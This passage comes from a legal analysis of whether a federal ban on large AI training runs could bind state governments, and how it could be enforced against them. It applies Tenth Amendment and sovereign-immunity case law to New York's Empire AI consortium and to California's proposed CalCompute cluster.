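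The justices who disliked *Garcia* hinted that they might revisit it. O'Connor wrote in *Gregory* that *Garcia* "constrained" the Court in considering how far the federal system limits Congress's commerce power. In *New York v. United States* a year later, she called the Court's path on these questions "unsteady", but did not revisit *Garcia* because Congress had not put states under the same law as private parties. In *Printz*, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that a balancing test might be relevant if a general federal law "excessively interfered" with the working of state governments. He cited *Usery*, noting that *Garcia* had overruled it, but did not need to decide the point.

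Chief Justice Rehnquist himself wrote the next important decision, *Reno v. Condon* (2000), which unanimously upheld a federal law binding on states. By then the Court also included O'Connor, Scalia and other justices sympathetic to the states, and a majority that wanted to revive *Usery* could have used the case to begin doing so.

A state that sued today would therefore probably lose in the lower courts, which have to follow *Garcia*. It would need the Supreme Court to overrule *Garcia* and then treat AI research as a protected function. Scalia's remark about excessive interference would give it a narrower argument, but no state has an obvious way to show that its government cannot function without training frontier models, since state governments managed without them until very recently.

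### Driver records and generally applicable laws

The transit authority lost partly because the law placed the same duty on private employers. The Court later called such laws generally applicable, and a court reviewing a ban would now first check whether it is generally applicable.

A law can be generally applicable and still require a state legislature to act. In *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), the state challenged a tax law that in effect forced it to issue bonds in registered form, with the owner's name on record. Congress had put similar pressure on private companies. South Carolina objected that it had to amend its statutes to comply. The Court replied that a state wishing to engage in a regulated activity must often do so, and that this did not make the law unconstitutional. Under *Baker*, a training ban would not be unconstitutional merely because a state had to rewrite the law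 that set up its computing programme.

*Reno v. Condon* concerned states' sale of drivers' personal information. To get a licence, a driver gives the state a name, address and photograph, and often other personal details. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Reno v. Condon*, explain that states routinely sold this information and that private companies collected and resold it. Wisconsin made about $8 million a year from such sales. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which generally stopped states from releasing personal details without the driver's consent. South Carolina's attorney general, Charlie Condon, sued to challenge the Act.

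South Carolina made two objections, the first of which was that the law commandeered state employees by making them spend time learning its rules and applying them to each request. Rehnquist accepted that compliance would take time and effort but held that this was an ordinary result of regulating something a state does. Congress had given South Carolina duties as an owner of databases (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal government can regulate state driver information*, 2000) and had not told it to help enforce a federal law against private people.

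The state also objected that Congress had singled out states, because only states issue driving licences. Rehnquist replied that the law was generally applicable. In the words of the syllabus of *Reno v. Condon*, Congress had regulated "the universe of entities" that supplied the market for drivers' information, which meant both the states that first supplied it and the private companies that bought and resold it.

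The Court was generous in finding the law generally applicable. The states and the resellers did different things, and without the states there would have been nothing to resell. Still, the presence of private resellers was enough for the Court. It therefore did not decide whether Congress may ever regulate states alone, and that question remains open.

### Evenhanded regulation after Murphy and Brackeen

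*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The law's defenders relied on *Condon*. Justice Samuel Alito answered that the driver-records law in that case applied equally to states and private actors, and that the special protection for states does not cover such evenhanded regulation. The betting law was different because it controlled what state legislatures could enact.

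Alito's rule has two conditions. Private parties must also carry on the activity, as they do when they train AI models, and Congress must regulate states and private parties evenhandedly. Alito did not say how equal the treatment has to be, or that every law falling short is invalid. If a law applied only to states, his rule would not protect it, and a court would then have to decide whether Congress had actually ordered the state to govern in a particular way.

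The Court applied the test in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 sets rules for state child-custody cases involving Native American children. Anyone who asks a court to remove such a child from the family must first make "active efforts" to keep the family together. Texas argued that this requirement was really an order to states, because state agencies bring most removal cases.

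The Court rejected the argument as part of a 7–2 decision (Ballotpedia, *Haaland v. Brackeen*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that the duty applied to "any party", including private people and agencies. The record had no evidence that states brought the vast majority of cases, and cases brought by private parties were easy to find. She found it implausible that Congress had aimed the duty mainly at states, let alone only at them. A duty that private parties can also perform is unlikely to require a state to use its powers as a government.

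Some of the Act's duties did fall on states alone. According to the syllabus of *Haaland v. Brackeen*, states had to keep records of placements and send final adoption decrees to the federal government. The Court upheld these duties for a different reason. State courts must apply federal law, and Congress may require them to do the modest record-keeping that goes with it. A university computing centre is not a court, so that reasoning would not support a reporting duty for AI clusters that applied only to states.

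*Anticommandeering & Indian Affairs Legislation* (2025), a law-journal essay, describes the majority's method as a "granular analysis" of each challenged provision. A court would probably examine a training ban the same way. It could uphold a prohibition that applied to everyone and strike down another section that gave orders only to state agencies.

### Three ways to draft a ban

Suppose Congress passed a ban in these words:

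> No person, including a State, may train an AI system using 10^25 or more operations.

A state would almost certainly lose a Tenth Amendment challenge to this sentence. Private companies do most training at this scale, so the limit covers an activity that both states and private actors engage in, and it applies equally to all of them. The state could not rely on the public purpose of its research, for the reasons Justice Stone gave in ruling against California in 1936. A conflicting state law would not help either, because Washington's constitution did not exempt its timber sale from federal law.

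The state's best remaining argument is that a ban goes further than a safety rule. California could keep running its railroad once it fixed the coupler, and San Antonio could keep running its buses if it paid overtime, but no similar fix would let a university continue the banned training. Although the older cases don't settle this point directly, their reasoning depends on whether the activity falls within Congress's power, and Congress can prohibit dangerous goods as well as regulate them. The university could also still use its cluster for smaller jobs, and the ban would not affect the rest of its research.

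Now suppose that Congress added an exception:

> No person, including a State, may train an AI system using 10^25 or more operations, except a company that holds a federal charter.

The ban's text would still cover "any person", but the large AI companies would apply for charters and resume training, while public universities, which are not companies, would remain banned indefinitely. Something like this could happen by accident if the final text of Sanders and Casar's bill let only companies apply for the charters needed to resume after the pause.

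A state would argue that this was in effect a ban on states alone, and *Brackeen* offers some support for that argument. Barrett relied on the lack of evidence that states brought nearly all the cases, which suggests that better evidence might have mattered. Here the state could try to supply such evidence by listing every private developer with a charter and every public cluster without one.

The federal government would reply that the ban also covered private universities, non-profit laboratories and unchartered companies. New York's Empire AI has private universities among its members, and they would be shut out along with the public ones. Congress would have exempted only chartered companies, leaving states under the ban with everyone else. In *Condon*, the Court accepted a law that fell first and most heavily on states, because the law also imposed duties on private resellers. A court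 would probably accept the charter exception for the same reason, provided that the ban still applied to actual private parties and not just hypothetical ones.

The state could also argue from *Baker*, where the Court noted that South Carolina had not claimed to be "singled out in a way that left it politically isolated and powerless". Companies with charters would have little reason to help states get them, and might prefer to have fewer competitors, so the states would lose their most powerful allies in Congress. But private universities would still lobby on the states' side, and the Court has never explained what evidence of isolation would be enough. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting public bodies apply for charters on the same terms as companies.

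The position is much less certain if Congress mentions only states:

> No State, and no public university or other body of a State, may train an AI system using 10^25 or more operations.

*Condon* left this question open. The federal government would argue that the wording still deals only with something the state does, and that Congress would not be telling any legislature to pass a law or any official to police private companies. Rehnquist gave the "owners of databases" reason separately from his finding that the law was generally applicable, so the first reason might be enough on its own. Congress also has the same commerce power over a state's training run whether or not it regulates anyone else's.

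But the Court has repeatedly linked Congress's power to regulate states to whether the same law also covers private parties. *Garcia* relied on the political process, which protects states better when private employers share their burden and lobby against it. In *Printz*, Scalia distinguished a general law that happens to affect states from one whose "whole object" is to direct the state executive. A ban on AI training that applied only to states would look more like the second. *Garcia* also acknowledged that the Constitution might place some limits on commerce laws affecting states, and cited *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), in which the Court refused to let Congress dictate where Oklahoma put its capital.

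A state would have a reasonable chance of winning against this wording, and a better one than against either of the other drafts. The government would also struggle to explain why a training run dangerous enough to ban at a public university should be legal at a private company. A court unsure about the constitutional question might take that as a sign that Congress was trying to control the states and was not worried about the danger of AI training.

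The objection to a sentence that applies only to states would largely disappear if Congress banned private training elsewhere in the law. The wage amendments that led to *Usery* and *Garcia* also applied to public employers, because the original Act already covered the private sector. When the Court upheld the amendments in *Garcia*, it compared the duties of public and private employers and did not ask whether Congress had imposed those duties in the same year or the same sentence.

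Congress could write a separate section for states into a ban on AI training, with penalties suited to a government, as it did in the driver-records law. That law excludes states and their agencies from its definition of "person" and subjects persons who break it to criminal fines. A state motor vehicle department with a policy or practice of substantial noncompliance instead faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 a day. The Court unanimously treated the law as generally applicable, despite the different penalties for states.

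## Empire AI: a New York consortium of public and private universities

California owned its railroad and a public authority ran San Antonio's buses, but Empire AI is harder to classify as a government operator. New York State provides most of the money and a state university provides the site, but a non-profit corporation runs the computers, and most of the institutions that use them are private. A federal training ban would bind most of these parties as it would a company, and the Tenth Amendment would give them no defence.

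### Members, board and money

Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI in 2024 to give academic researchers computing power that few universities could afford alone. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026) lists ten members. The State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY) are public. The eight private members are Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the University of Rochester, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Rochester Institute of Technology, Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine and the Flatiron Institute, which is part of the Simons Foundation, a private charity.

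The members work through Empire AI Consortium, Inc., which is a New York not-for-profit corporation according to *Loeb Guides Consortium in Formation and Launch of Empire AI* (2024), an account by its lawyers, Loeb & Loeb. Its chair is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. The board has 16 members, 14 of them voting, and meets the size and composition rules set by the governor and legislature, according to an Empire AI press release. SUNY, its Buffalo campus and CUNY all have people on the board. The state's technology office, NYSTAR, has only an observer, according to Empire AI's *Governance*. Robert Harrison, the interim executive director, explains in *Institutional member representatives* that the members' representatives also meet every week to help direct operations.

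The project is backed by more than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, the Central New York Business Journal reports. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) describes the remaining $160 million or so as private investment. That may be slightly imprecise, since each member institution contributes money and two of them are public.

### Who owns the site and the machines

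Empire AI's first computer, Alpha, started running at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, in October 2024. The second, Beta, came fully online in August 2026 and sits in a bioinformatics centre on the university's medical campus, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). The third, Gamma, will have its own 46,000-square-foot building on the North Campus. Officials broke ground on November 19, 2026, and University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the opening date. In August 2026, the governor's office had expected it to be finished by the end of 2027.

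State law provides for a "state-owned research and computing facility" at Buffalo that the consortium operates and manages (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024). The budget bill that created the programme, the New York State Senate's *S. 8308--C* (2024), lets SUNY lease land to the consortium for up to 20 years but not sell it. The land and any "improvements" on it go back to SUNY when the lease ends, or sooner if the site stops being an AI computing centre. In December 2025, King, then SUNY's chancellor, asked the university's trustees to authorise the lease (*Ground Lease*, 2025).

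SUNY therefore owns the land. Who owns the building is less clear. The term "state-owned" suggests that the state owns it from the first day, but a clause returning improvements to SUNY at the end suggests that the consortium holds them until then. The signed lease may settle this.

The computers seem to belong to private bodies. Alpha came from the Simons Foundation. Empire AI's *Who We Are* describes it as a gift, but Loeb & Loeb, whose lawyers drafted the agreements, describe it as a loan of equipment, and their account is probably more reliable. The state's economic development agency approved $40 million for the consortium to buy Beta, which suggests that the consortium owns it.

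This would matter little under a ban on training, which binds whoever does the training, but it could matter under a law that imposed duties on the owner of a data centre.

### Is the consortium an arm of the state?

If the consortium were an arm of the state, it would be immune from private lawsuits, and a ban that applies to a "person" might not cover it. The Supreme Court restated the test for that status in *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* in March 2026.

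According to the National Law Review, the first consideration in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion for a unanimous Court was whether the state set up the body as a separate legal person liable for its own judgments. The clearest evidence is that the body is a corporation with the usual powers, which SCOTUSblog lists from the opinion as "to sue and be sued, hold property, make contracts, and incur debt". New Jersey Transit had these powers.

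New Jersey pointed out that its statute called the corporation an "instrumentality of the State", but that term lacks the historical weight of the corporate form, according to the syllabus on FindLaw. New Jersey also pointed out that it appointed the board and that its governor could veto the board's decisions. Genova Burns' *Structure Over Labels* (2026) reports that the Court acknowledged this "substantial control" but still ruled against the corporation. State funding doesn't change the result either. The school board in the 1977 case that *Galette* drew on received funding and guidance from Ohio, according to Illinois Lawyer Now, but it still was not an arm of the state.

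Empire AI Consortium, Inc. has a weaker case for being part of the state than New Jersey Transit had. It is a non-profit corporation with private universities on its board, and the state's technology office has no vote there. It can hold a lease and buy a supercomputer in its own name. Under the 2024 law, its lease must require it to indemnify SUNY against injury and damage claims arising from its use of the site. If the consortium were simply part of the state, the state would be indemnifying itself.

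Another clause in the same law treats the lessee as "a state agency", but only for the rules on contracts with businesses owned by women and members of minority groups. The legislature would have had little need for this clause if the consortium were already a state agency.

New York would reply that the facility is "state-owned", that taxpayers cover about two-thirds of the cost, and that the consortium must send the governor and legislative leaders certified accounts every year. From May 2027 the state's development corporation must also publish an annual report on the institute, including whether the recipient of its money has kept to its contract, under the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024). These controls are real, but they are the kind a funder has, and a court would almost certainly find that the consortium is not an arm of the state.

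### Who would have to obey

The consortium would have to obey a training ban like any other company. As a corporation, it is a "person" under the ordinary federal definition, so it could not use the argument from *Stevens* that the word excludes states. The eight private members are in the same position. The Supreme Court held in *Bond v. United States* (2011) that a private party may argue in court that a federal law invades the powers of the states. But the party would have to show that the ban did so, and a rule about how Columbia may use a computer does not order New York State to do anything.

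The federal appeals court for New York held in *Dube v. State University of New York* (1990) that SUNY is an integral part of the state's government, and in 2004 it gave CUNY's senior colleges the same status. A plaintiff might ask the court to reconsider after *Galette*, because state law makes SUNY a corporation too. If the two systems kept their status, they could argue that an unclear ban did not cover them.

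Even if they won completely on that point, they might not get a training run. The consortium would have to schedule the job, and it would be bound by the ban. The Justice Department could ask a court to order the consortium to refuse any job above the limit, whoever submitted it.

The two public systems would also have little hope of a constitutional exemption from a ban that met the evenhandedness test in *Murphy*, in large part because Empire AI has both public and private members. A SUNY professor and a Cornell professor submit the same kind of job to the same queue for the same chips, which makes this a clear example of an activity that both states and private parties carry on.

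New York could try to improve its position by ending the lease and having SUNY run the site with its own machines. SUNY would then be the operator, so the consortium's duty to obey would no longer be an obstacle. This would help only if the ban's wording left out states. If the ban named them, the state would still have to stop the run.

A ban would bind individual researchers at all ten institutions personally. In practice, researchers design the models and submit the jobs, so a ban on "developing" a system might affect them more than the consortium, which supplies the chips. Congress could avoid an argument over who did the training by also forbidding anyone from knowingly supplying computing for a banned run.

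### How long would Beta need?

A ban with a computing threshold affects Empire AI only if its machines can reach that threshold. S. 2938, the testing bill, would apply from 10^26 operations, and the Sanders and Casar pause would reportedly apply from 10^25.

Beta has 288 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at its peak, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 40% of the peak is useful, each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. If a single job also had every chip, day and night, without a breakdown, Beta would do 2.88 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 3.5 × 10^8 seconds, or 11 years.

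The 40% is the least certain of these assumptions. Even if the chips ran at their full peak, Beta would need 4.4 years. Some developers train with 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve either estimate. These changes would not bring 10^26 within reach of a normal research project, and the machine would be obsolete before it finished.

On the same assumptions, Beta would reach the lower threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months. But no single user gets the whole machine. According to Columbia's page, each institution gets 700,000 "service units" a year, and an hour on one Beta chip uses two of them. An institution that used its whole allocation on Beta would get 350,000 chip-hours, equal to about 40 chips running all year. A new Columbia project can initially request 2,000 units, enough for about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, which is less than a two-thousandth of 10^25.

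HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), commissioned by the support group Friends of Empire AI, projects that Gamma will be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta. Gamma's building will provide up to 15 megawatts of electricity for computing, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026). If chips like Beta's took 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the supporting equipment, 15 megawatts would be enough for about 7,500.

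| Hardware | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One member's yearly allocation, all spent on Beta | 8 years | 79 years |
| All of Beta (288 chips) | 13 months | 11 years |
| Five times Beta (1,440 chips) | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| 15 megawatts of Beta's chips (7,500) | 15 days | 5 months |

The last row is an upper limit, and the cost makes it unlikely. Beta cost about $139,000 a chip, including storage and networking, so 7,500 chips at that price would cost about $1 billion, twice Empire AI's entire funding. Newer chips will do more computing per dollar and per watt, so Gamma could still end up well above the third row.

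A ban at 10^26 would therefore make little difference to Empire AI for some years. A pause at 10^25 would forbid a training run that would take Gamma two or three months. Such a run is technically feasible but would mean shutting out all other users. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened.

Two other features of a ban could affect ordinary users much sooner. The estimates assume that a researcher trains a model from scratch, but many academics fine-tune a published model, meaning they train it further on their own data. If the law counted the operations the original developer had used, a small fine-tuning job could be over the limit before it began. The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban some systems by capability, including the ability to help design biological weapons. HR&A counted 47 biotech and life-science projects among the 139 that Empire AI had supported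 by November 2025. Most of them presumably come nowhere near that capability, but their researchers would have to find out what the law prohibited.

### Would S. 4214 stop Gamma?

S. 4214, the data centre moratorium, would stop construction at Gamma if the site met either the bill's size test or its "at scale" test.

Gamma appears to fall below the bill's size threshold. Racks like Beta's, with 72 chips each, would easily exceed the bill's 20 kilowatts, so the size test depends on whether the site can draw more than 20 megawatts. If the published 15 megawatts covers only the computers, cooling and other equipment would have to draw more than 5 megawatts to exceed that limit. That is unlikely, because the building will use outside air for most of its cooling and the university expects it to be among the most efficient of its kind. However, Empire AI's plans run through the coming decade, and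 a later expansion could exceed 20 megawatts.

The other test, developing or operating AI models "at scale", is harder to apply because the phrase is undefined. The consortium would argue that the 20-megawatt threshold shows what Congress considered large, and that it would serve no purpose if a smaller academic cluster counted anyway. The federal government would answer that the two definitions are alternatives, and that the size test still has a purpose because it covers big data centres whatever they run, while the other covers sites that exist for AI. It could then quote Hochul, who has called Beta "the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country", and argue that a much larger successor must count as "at scale".

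The government has the slightly better argument, though a court could go either way. If the government won, the groundbreaking would not protect Gamma, since under the bill construction "may not commence or proceed". Beta could keep running where it is now. The consortium could not use a state's argument from *Gregory*, because the consortium itself is developing the site. New York, as the owner, might raise that argument, but a judge could order the consortium and its contractors to stop work.

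Gamma would also have trouble meeting the bill's condition that later data centres receive no government subsidy. A state can deny that paying for its own computer is a subsidy, but New York would find this much harder to argue because it is giving public money to a separate corporation.

### New York's own pause, and its exemption

New York has already slowed data centre construction under its own authority. In 2026 its legislature passed a bill for a one-year pause on state permits for data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. Instead of acting on the bill, Governor Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14. The order halts discretionary permits from the state's environmental department for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more until another state department finishes a study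 of the industry's effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul has suggested the halt will last about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order does not ban all data centre construction.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for research, and Columbia tells its researchers that the exemption covers Empire AI. At 15 megawatts, Gamma would probably have been too small for either the order or the legislature's bill to apply, even without an exemption.

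An exemption from a state rule does not protect anyone from a federal one. Hochul ordered state officials to hold back certain permits, and the exemption only limits that order. It gives Empire AI no right to train a model or finish a building, and a valid federal ban would override even a state licence to do so. The Supreme Court decided a similar conflict in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). California allowed patients to grow cannabis for medical use, and county officials had concluded that Diane Monson was obeying state law, but federal agents destroyed her six plants. The Court held, 6–3, that Congress could ban growing cannabis for medical use even where state law allowed it.

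Empire AI would need an exemption from Congress, and New York has a new reason to ask for one. In November 2026 the state announced a centre at Binghamton University, another SUNY campus, where 80 experts are to use Empire AI's computers for safety research and independent evaluations of advanced AI systems. Testing a system is different from training it, so a pause on training might leave much of this work unaffected. But the Sanders and Casar bill would also forbid anyone to acquire a superintelligent system. Unless the final text allowed testing, the centre could not lawfully obtain such a system to test, even at the state's request.

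## CalCompute and the University of California: applying the ban and its penalties to the state itself

New York put a private corporation between itself and its AI computers, but California's plan does not. If the state builds CalCompute as the law proposes, a state university will probably own and run the machines, and a federal training ban would apply to the state itself. The Ban Act's penalties are harder to apply to a state.

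### What SB 53 creates

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is best known for its rules on private developers of very large models. It also added section 11546.8 to California's Government Code (text on Counsel Stack), which places a consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency to design "a public cloud computing cluster" called CalCompute. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The agency's secretary would appoint four from universities and national laboratories and four for their technical expertise. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint three from groups such as consumer advocates.

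The consortium's members must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible". The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it. The section does not specify who owns the cluster, but if it is placed within the university, the university is the obvious owner. The agency must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium then dissolves.

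None of this takes effect until the Legislature appropriates money for it, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) appropriated none. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the state had appointed no members. That month's budget review left CalCompute out, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its list of agency reports, showed the January deadline but no filing. At the start of December there was still no sign of an appropriation or of official members.

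A volunteer version exists. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that his independent group formed a consortium and that the agency "gave us their blessing". The members include researchers from seven California universities, and New York's Empire AI also takes part. The group expects to publish a report by January 1. In a funding appeal under the name CalCompute, it asked for about $13,700 for language models and rented computing, and described itself as a coalition, not a government agency. The agency's blessing is not an appointment by the officials named in the statute, so the volunteers' report would probably not count as the official one, though the Legislature could still use it.

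The official CalCompute project may still get funding. On November 16 the agency published recommendations from a panel of experts, who want CalCompute to be publicly owned and available to independent researchers for testing advanced AI systems. The panel proposes funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

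The university already has its own computers, including those at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. It is also considering in-house alternatives to commercial AI products but has made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. A ban could therefore affect the university before CalCompute exists.

### What a ban would leave in place

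A training ban would not repeal section 11546.8, and under *Murphy* Congress could not order the Legislature to repeal it. Congress would also have no reason to, because the section requires a consortium to write a plan, which its members could still finish after a ban took effect. The plan covers costs, governance, staffing and partnerships with companies. It must also recommend rules for choosing users and projects, which could naturally include a cap on job size that matched the federal limit.

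The state could then build the cluster and run permitted work on it. Researchers could train smaller models, run published ones, and work on the wildfire forecasting and climate science the Legislature mentioned in its findings. They could also test other developers' systems if the ban let them obtain those systems.

As at Empire AI, a small fine-tuning job could count as a forbidden run. Safety researchers often train a published model further to find out what it could be made to do. California's SB 53, which sets rules for developers, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If Congress instead counted only the operations that the new developer adds, it would avoid this problem but let developers build on a banned model in small steps.

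### The objection that Congress is cancelling a policy choice

California's legislators could object that the right to keep a statute is worth little if Congress forbids what they want to do under it. Romo told StateScoop that communities need "some kind of sense of control" over private AI companies, and a legislature might reasonably conclude that such control requires a powerful public model. A ban would prevent the state from having one, however strongly Californians supported the idea. It would stop the training run just as surely as if Congress had told the Legislature not to authorise it.

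The loss is real, but the argument would protect nearly everything a state operates, because nearly all of it begins with a policy choice by the legislature. California chose to own a railroad, and in 1936 the Court still required it to use safe couplers. If a state statute authorizing an activity were enough to defeat federal law, a state could exempt any business from Congress's rules by passing a law to set it up.

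Stopping a training run also differs in practice from giving orders to a legislature. In *New York v. United States*, Justice O'Connor worried that when Congress makes states regulate on its behalf, state officials take the blame for a federal decision. A ban on training avoids this confusion because federal officials would enforce it, and Californians who disliked it would know to complain to Congress. The state would not have to pass a law or defend the policy as its own.

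The objection also overstates what California has chosen so far. The Legislature has asked for a plan for a public cluster but has not decided to train a frontier model.

### If the university trained anyway

If the university started a training run above the limit and refused to stop it, sovereign immunity would not prevent the Justice Department from suing. In *United States v. Texas* (1892), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court reasoned that the states accepted suits by the United States when they joined the Union, because otherwise force might be the only way to settle their disputes. The department could ask a federal judge for an emergency order against the Regents, the university's governing board, and the judge could enforce the order with daily fines.

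Fines of this kind can work on governments. In the 1980s a federal judge ordered the city of Yonkers, New York, to allow public housing in white neighbourhoods, and the city council voted the plan down. The judge imposed fines on the city that doubled every day, and separately fined the councillors who had voted no. The council gave in as the city faced ruinous costs. In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the judge should not have fined the councillors before finding out whether the fines on the city would be enough. A judge would find it easier to stop a training run, since that does not require anyone to vote.

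The Justice Department could also sue individual officials under *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railroad rates and set heavy penalties for charging more. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific railway sued, and a federal judge ordered Edward Young, the state's attorney general, not to enforce the new rates while the case went on. Young tried to enforce them anyway, and the judge held him in contempt. Young claimed the state's immunity, but the Supreme Court held that it does not protect an official who enforces an unconstitutional law. Courts have since applied the same reasoning to officials who violate federal statutes.

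The federal government does not need *Young* to get past immunity, but an order addressed to the person who can stop the job is still useful. For CalCompute, that person would probably be the director of the computing centre. High rank would not protect an official from such an order. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Court upheld an injunction against the governor of Texas, who had used troops to hold down oil production after a federal court ordered state officials not to restrict it.

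A judge can stop a training run only if someone knows about it. Sanders and Casar want their proposed federal agency to monitor advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would presumably include inspecting computing centres. The university already undergoes similar oversight, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the research reactors at its Irvine and Davis campuses. An AI inspector could compare a cluster's job log with its electricity records. If private data centres had to open their records too, the university would have little basis for a Tenth Amendment objection, for the same reasons that South Carolina lost in *Reno v. Condon*. It would have a stronger objection to an order that its staff inspect other people's data centres.

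Prosecutors could also charge the employees responsible. Even elected office gives little protection. Prosecutors accused Edgar Gillock, a Tennessee state senator, of taking money in return for using his position, and in *United States v. Gillock* (1980) the Supreme Court refused to let him keep evidence of his legislative acts out of the trial. The Regents' approval of a banned training run would not protect an engineer either.

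### Why most private suits would fail

Congress might also want private citizens to enforce the ban, for example by letting people who live near a data centre sue for damages, but most of those suits would fail against a state.

In 1992 a group of probation officers sued Maine in federal court for unpaid overtime. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court decided in *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996) that Congress could not use its commerce powers to remove a state's immunity in federal court. The officers lost their case and sued again in Maine's own courts. In *Alden v. Maine* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled against them, 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that immunity was part of the states' standing in the constitutional design, so Congress could not avoid it by authorizing suits in state courts instead.

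Under *Alden*, Maine still had to obey the wage law, and Kennedy said that the federal government could sue on the workers' behalf. He also pointed out that it had not sent even one lawyer to do so. The dissenters, led by Justice David Souter, thought it unrealistic to expect the Labor Department to pursue every claim against every state. Their objection is a good one for overtime claims, since states have millions of employees. It is less worrying for a training ban, because very few public computers could be used to violate the ban and federal officials would have strong reasons to enforce it.

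Congress could not get around state immunity by sending private complaints to an agency. The South Carolina State Ports Authority refused to let a cruise company dock a ship at Charleston because passengers would gamble on board. The company complained to the Federal Maritime Commission, where an administrative judge would have heard the case much as a court would. In *Federal Maritime Commission v. South Carolina State Ports Authority* (2002), the Supreme Court held, again 5–4, that the state was immune there too. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the commission could still investigate the port on its own initiative, even if a private party supplied the information.

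A private person who discovered a forbidden run at the university could therefore report it to the new federal agency, which could bring its own case. She might also sue the computing director under *Young* for an order to stop the run, but it is doubtful that a court would allow the suit. In *Seminole Tribe*, the Court rejected a *Young* suit against Florida's governor because Congress had written a narrower remedy into the statute. If Congress gave the new agency detailed powers to enforce the ban, a court might decide that Congress did not want private injunctions as well. *Young* also doesn't allow damages for past violations.

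Congress can override state immunity under a few other powers. In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), the Court let a former state trooper sue Texas under a law protecting veterans' jobs, because states gave up their immunity to laws that Congress passes to build and maintain the armed forces. *Torres* probably would not apply to a ban on AI training, even if supporters called it a national security measure, because the ban would not raise or maintain any armed force. A state can also consent to private suits.

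The university's own immunity is less certain than it was. *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997) concerned a job at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the university ran for the federal government. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the university did not lose its immunity merely because the federal government would pay any judgment. But the Regents are a corporation that can sue, hold property and make contracts, and these features counted against New Jersey Transit in *Galette*. The university would reply that, unlike New Jersey Transit, it has a place in the state constitution. It would probably keep its immunity, but private plaintiffs now have a reason to challenge it.

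### Dissolving a university

The Ban Act's "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company and cancel its charter, according to MeriTalk. This makes almost no sense for the University of California, which the state founded in 1868 and the California constitution of 1879 made a public trust under the Regents, according to the State of California's *University of California*. The governor appoints 18 of the 26 Regents, with the state senate's approval, and is also the board's president.

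The University of California has no ordinary company charter to cancel, so to dissolve it a federal judge would have to set aside part of the state constitution and close hospitals and classrooms that had nothing to do with AI. The Supreme Court held in *Coyle* that Congress may not choose where Oklahoma puts its capital, so it is hard to see how Congress could abolish a state's main public university. A court would very probably refuse, finding either that Congress had not clearly authorised the dissolution or that Congress lacked the power to order it.

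Another of the bill's reported penalties, the loss of authorisation to operate, would work in a narrower form. A court could permanently bar the university from advanced AI development but let it continue its other work. This would affect the AI project much as dissolution affects an AI company.

Banking law suggests how Congress might draft a penalty for a public university. When a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, federal regulators can begin proceedings to end its charter, which the federal government granted. If the convicted bank has a state charter, they can take away its federal deposit insurance while leaving its charter in place. Congress could similarly take away a federal permission from a public university and leave the institution under state control.

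### Seizing the chips

Forfeiture of assets connected with a violation is easier to apply to a state, because the university's chips are property like any other. Sovereign immunity would not protect the university against the United States.

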